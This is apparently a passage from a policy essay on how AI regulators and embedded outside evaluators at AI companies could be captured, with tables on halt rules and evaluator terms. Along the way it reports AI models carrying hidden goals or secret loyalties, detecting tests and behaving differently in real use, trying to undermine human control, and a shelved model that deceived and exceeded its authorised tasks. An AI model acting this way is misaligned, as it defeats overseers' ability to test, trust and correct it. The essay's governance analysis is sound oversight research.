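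AI systems could also refuse illegal orders if their developers trained them to follow the law. But copies of one model would tend to make the same choice, so the protection would depend on how a few people had trained it. Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that independent groups check models for secret loyalties.

The paper also predicts that advanced AI will help leaders find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Governments have done this without AI, as Venezuela's did when it annulled a judge's appointment instead of impeaching him. With AI, a government could search a whole legal system for weaknesses much faster. Legislators could run the same search on a bill before passing it. But the government has the easier task, because it needs only one weakness, while its opponents must find them all and win the votes to fix them.

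This argument about what AI could do rests on scenarios and some laboratory demonstrations of models with hidden goals, not on cases of captured regulators. The April 2025 paper said that all its main risks required AI far beyond what then existed. Amodei now writes that AI is surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", so AI that capable is getting closer. Even then, obedient AI would remove the check of people refusing orders only if governments put it in charge of work that officials and soldiers do now.

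In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq finds no general justification for a right to have a human decide one's case, and instead proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. A well-designed system might well treat licence applicants more fairly than a partisan official would. But Huq was writing about how states treat individuals, and a machine that is accurate in ordinary cases could still obey an unlawful order from whoever controls it.

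AI also differs from earlier subjects of oversight because the overseer may not understand it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six existing arrangements, which range from COMPAS to frontier models. COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. It does little better than untrained volunteers, and anyone with statistical training could check it if its owner disclosed the method. Some frontier models can detect a test and change their behaviour, so an assessor with access to the model may still not learn what it does in real use.

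Rost finds that these arrangements are worst at giving people reasons they can assess and ways to challenge decisions. They are better at correcting systems and coping with failures, which depend more on good institutional design. He made all the ratings himself and offers the pattern as a hypothesis. He also notes that the most capable systems have some of the weakest oversight rules, so six cases can't show whether the problems come from the gap in ability or from the weak rules.

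If Rost is right, capture would be at least as hard to detect in an AI regulator as in an audit office. When a regulator clears a model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the model fooled the tests, the staff made an honest mistake, or the head of the office wanted it cleared. Publishing the tests and letting a second team repeat them would help.

### Would a strong regulator be more dangerous?

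In *Slaughter*, Chief Justice Roberts complained that voters can't hold officials responsible if they are protected from dismissal. That complaint is stronger against an AI regulator than against a trade commission, because an official who can halt AI development could decide which companies survive, and perhaps which countries lead. If nobody could dismiss that official, a mistake would be very hard to correct. The post would also be tempting to capture, because whoever controlled it could stop every rival's model and spare their own. On this view, a weak regulator is safer because nobody would gain much by capturing it.

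The FRONTIER Act would let a secretary limit an emergency order to particular people or uses, so the secretary could suspend a model for the public but let federal agencies keep using it. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity. An order meant to prevent a disaster could therefore give a government the exclusive access to powerful AI that Forethought warns about.

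A government can force AI models off the market even when its AI regulator is weak. The Commerce Department did this to Anthropic's models in June 2026 without any of the FRONTIER Act's powers. A law that sets out the grounds for doing so, deadlines and a right of appeal may therefore reduce the danger.

Legislators can also split the power so that capturing one office isn't enough. Suppose the president's party has a 20 per cent chance of capturing each of two bodies, independently, and that a captured body will order unjustified halts and block necessary ones.

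| Who can order a halt | Chance that capture allows an unjustified halt | Chance that capture blocks a necessary halt |
|---|---|---|
| One body alone | 20% | 20% |
| Two bodies, which must agree | 4% | 36% |
| Either of two bodies | 36% | 4% |

Requiring both bodies to agree to a halt protects companies from abuse but makes it easier to block a halt that the public needs. Letting either body act alone has the opposite effects. A law could combine the two rules by letting either body stop a model for a few days and requiring both to agree to a longer halt. This works only if different people control the two bodies. If the same party captures both, all four figures for two bodies return to 20 per cent.

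The FRONTIER Act lets one secretary order both the short halt and the long one, with a court's review at the end. Anthropic's draft requires a judge from the start, which could be too slow if a model is already helping someone make a weapon. A better arrangement would let the secretary act at once and make the order lapse within days unless a judge confirmed it. The judge would need independent technical advice to avoid relying on the secretary's staff or the company to explain the risk.

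The objection is therefore strongest against a regulator that is run by one person, can choose whom to stop, and answers to no court. It is much weaker against a body that can order only short, general halts that apply to government users as well as the public. Such a body would be less useful to a president who wanted to keep a powerful model to himself, because a halt would stop him from using it too.

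Insurance theory suggests that politicians may accept such limits while they are unsure who will govern next. Forethought similarly argues that even powerful leaders have reason to support protections if they can't be sure that they would be the ones to benefit from a coup. But leaders have less reason to accept limits once they believe that control of AI would keep their party in office, so legislators would do better to set the limits before any leader believes this.

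## How outside evaluators of AI companies could be captured

The outsiders who see the most of a frontier developer's work have access because the company invited them. Its executives, rather than government ministers, are therefore the most likely to capture them.

Outside evaluators used to mostly test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether models covertly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a new model internally, often long before the public gets it. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which nobody can judge from the model alone. Evaluators embedded in the company can examine both its internal use of models and its monitoring, but only as far as the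 company lets them.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information, because some of it would help rivals or criminals. Instead it lets outsiders study the information and publish their conclusions.

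Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require METR to remove information in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR's team normally can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators see less, and those on the most restrictive terms need the company's approval to publish.

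METR had already criticised Anthropic under weaker terms. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from AI automating research was very low. The report had also counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) concluded that the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but let METR publish it without redactions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

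A captured evaluator would not have made these findings. But all three reviews reached the same conclusion as Anthropic, that the overall risk was low, so they don't show how the company would treat an evaluator who called a valuable model too dangerous to use.

In a separate METR assessment, the company still controlled which evidence readers could see. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other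 developers go faster. That is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, but the redactions leave readers unable to check the assessment's conclusion.

In March, by contrast, METR (2026) had found all five redactions in a review of sabotage risks acceptable. The two subjects differ, so the increase doesn't prove that Anthropic has become more secretive. The acceleration study also began before the October announcement, and its terms let Anthropic redact anything not public. The newer categories are narrower, but Anthropic still interprets them.

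The public can learn something even from a heavily redacted report. In August, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put its central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Without METR, nobody outside the company would have known that the estimate was so close to two.

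### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations with narrower tasks. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

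Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves the individual staff, decides on each request for more access, and may ask for redactions. Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap if Apollo is right that the worst risks arise from internal use. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

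Apollo accepted a different restriction. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's pilots with outside evaluators fall short of that promise, and Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz still welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to let anyone in. He is more doubtful about Goodfire, whose role looks to him like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI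 considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### Auditors under the White House accord

In September 2026 several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards exist.

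The industry has no common rules on what evaluators should see or how they should report, so the evaluators' position will depend mostly on their contracts.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce and Apollo at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves Transluce's individual staff | Each company hires its own |
| Who sets the scope | METR, within a broad remit | OpenAI and the evaluator agree on it | Depends on the contract |
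| Who grants access | Anthropic, with a few fixed exclusions | OpenAI | The company |
| Who can redact or delay a report | Anthropic can redact within set categories | OpenAI can ask for redactions or a delay | Depends on the contract |
| Who can end the arrangement | Presumably Anthropic | The pilots expire, and OpenAI must agree to any sequel | Presumably the company |

### Which methods carry over from courts

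An AI company's leaders can use gentler versions of most methods that governments have used on courts. They can leave an awkward subject out of an evaluator's scope, much as Hungary's parliament stopped its constitutional court from reviewing most tax laws. They can also redact the evidence behind a finding, which is a milder form of the Polish prime minister's refusal to publish court judgments. OpenAI could turn down a Transluce evaluator, much as Poland's President Duda refused to swear in judges, although OpenAI has good reason to screen people who will see its secrets.

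Some governments offered judges generous terms to leave. A developer can similarly offer an evaluator's staff better-paid jobs, or buy the whole organisation. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods, which should reduce this temptation. An evaluator that wants another contract may also avoid examining sensitive areas, as some state audit offices have done.

A company can drop its outside evaluator, whereas governments pack courts because they usually can't get rid of them. An evaluator also has no seats for the company to fill, so the comparison with court-packing fails. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic's terms, published a month later, don't seem to have changed this.

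Evaluators have one advantage over judges. A judge who resigns in protest gives the government a vacancy to fill, but an evaluator that quits can say publicly that it no longer has confidence in the company. The threat of this is strongest when the evaluator is well known and hard to replace. It is weaker if a confidentiality agreement stops the evaluator from giving its reasons, or if the evaluator wants to keep other business with the company.

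Gyges also objects that METR is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to give up the audit. These ties are a good reason to discount METR's reassurances, but they make its criticisms more convincing, much as voters have more reason to believe an accusation against a government when it comes from an ally.

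### OpenAI's board in 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had far more formal power over the company than any evaluator has now. On 17 November it dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to him and any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within days. Of the six directors before the dismissal, only Adam D'Angelo joined the new board.

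OpenAI's board chose its own members and had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but it could not make staff and investors accept his dismissal. It gave them little reason to, because it never publicly explained what he had done. A law firm hired by the new board later concluded that the dismissal came from a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore better evidence of the limits of a board's power than of how OpenAI treats safety warnings.

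OpenAI has since created a Safety and Security Committee, in 2024, and restructured, in October 2025. Altman was on the committee at first but left in September 2024. Under the restructuring, the foundation appoints and can remove the company's directors, and the committee can stop the release of a model. Delaware's attorney general required the committee's chair to stay off the company's board. But every other foundation director, including Altman, sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring. Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least one more director who was not on the company's board.

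These rules make the committee's powers clearer than the old board's were, but staff and investors might still reject an expensive decision, especially one the committee could not fully explain without revealing secrets.

### Three dismissals and a shelved model

In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust", and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

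The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company that holds dangerous secrets needs rules about them, and safety staff can break those rules too. But OpenAI wrote the rules and also judged whether the researchers had broken them. In Hungary, the judge András Kovács got his post back because a court independent of his boss could examine his suspension.

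The dismissals could weaken outside evaluators even if they were justified, because evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. An employee who isn't sure what is allowed may tell them nothing. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Extending that protection to reports made to an embedded evaluator would help.

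Two weeks before the dismissals, news came out that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. The decision suggests that the company's internal safety work has real influence. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quotes the head of safety, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

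Shelving a nearly finished model is expensive, so this is better evidence than a promise. But a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A safety team's independence matters most when its advice conflicts with what the company's leaders want, and we don't know whether any OpenAI executive wanted to release the shelved model anyway.

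### Who should choose and pay the evaluators

The best-supported safeguard is to stop companies from choosing and paying their own evaluators. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

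Anthropic also thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. Neither source exists yet, so Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, according to 春夏冬. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but an evaluator that is also a business partner has an obvious reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

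Even with a fund, the company would still control access to its systems, and a government that ran the fund could favour evaluators who suited it. Assigning evaluators at random from a list of qualified ones would limit the influence of both the company and the government.

Licensing could help decide who belongs on that list. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that ordinary auditing won't yet work for loss-of-control risk, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. The researchers in Gujarat could check an auditor by measuring a chimney's emissions again, but nobody can yet check an AI evaluator's judgment so easily. A licence that tested evaluators' methods might therefore lock in bad methods or give the licensing office an excuse to exclude critics. Rules on shareholdings, recent jobs and close personal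 ties would be easier to apply fairly, although strict rules would exclude many of the few people with the right skills.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests making evaluators' work easier to check by having them verify or refute specific safety claims. Their findings would then depend less on overall impressions. But if the company chooses the claims, it also controls which questions the evaluators answer.

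### Fixed terms, publication and second opinions

Short contracts let a company capture outside evaluation by replacing strict evaluators, without influencing any of them. Suppose half of all evaluators are strict and half are lenient, and each year a company keeps a lenient evaluator but replaces a strict one with another chosen at random. The chance that it has a lenient evaluator rises from 50 per cent in the first year to 75 per cent in the second and about 88 per cent in the third. With four-year contracts, the chance would stay at 50 per cent until the fifth year.

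OpenAI's pilots last weeks or months. Transluce's runs from early December to around mid-January, and the two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027. They have not settled the details of that assessment, so Transluce may be writing its findings while it negotiates its next round of access. A term of several years, which OpenAI could end early only for stated reasons such as a leak, would remove the pressure this creates. Making the term non-renewable would help further, as it does for constitutional judges.

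A right to publish does little good if the company can remove the evidence. Apollo's agreement bars OpenAI from requesting redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. This is a good rule, but OpenAI could still cite confidentiality. Someone independent of both sides should settle such disputes within a short deadline. An unredacted copy should also go to a body outside the company. Transluce's copy goes to a committee of OpenAI's own foundation, which is better than nothing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the full version of METR's acceleration report. Legislators could then read the evidence without giving it to Anthropic's competitors.

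Having several evaluators makes it harder for a company to silence or replace them all, but only if their work overlaps. OpenAI has four, but each covers its own subject, so if one missed a problem, the others might never look for it. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators with METR's level of access, each publishing its own analysis of the company's risks. Readers could then compare their conclusions, and if a company dropped one evaluator, the others could still report what that evaluator had found.
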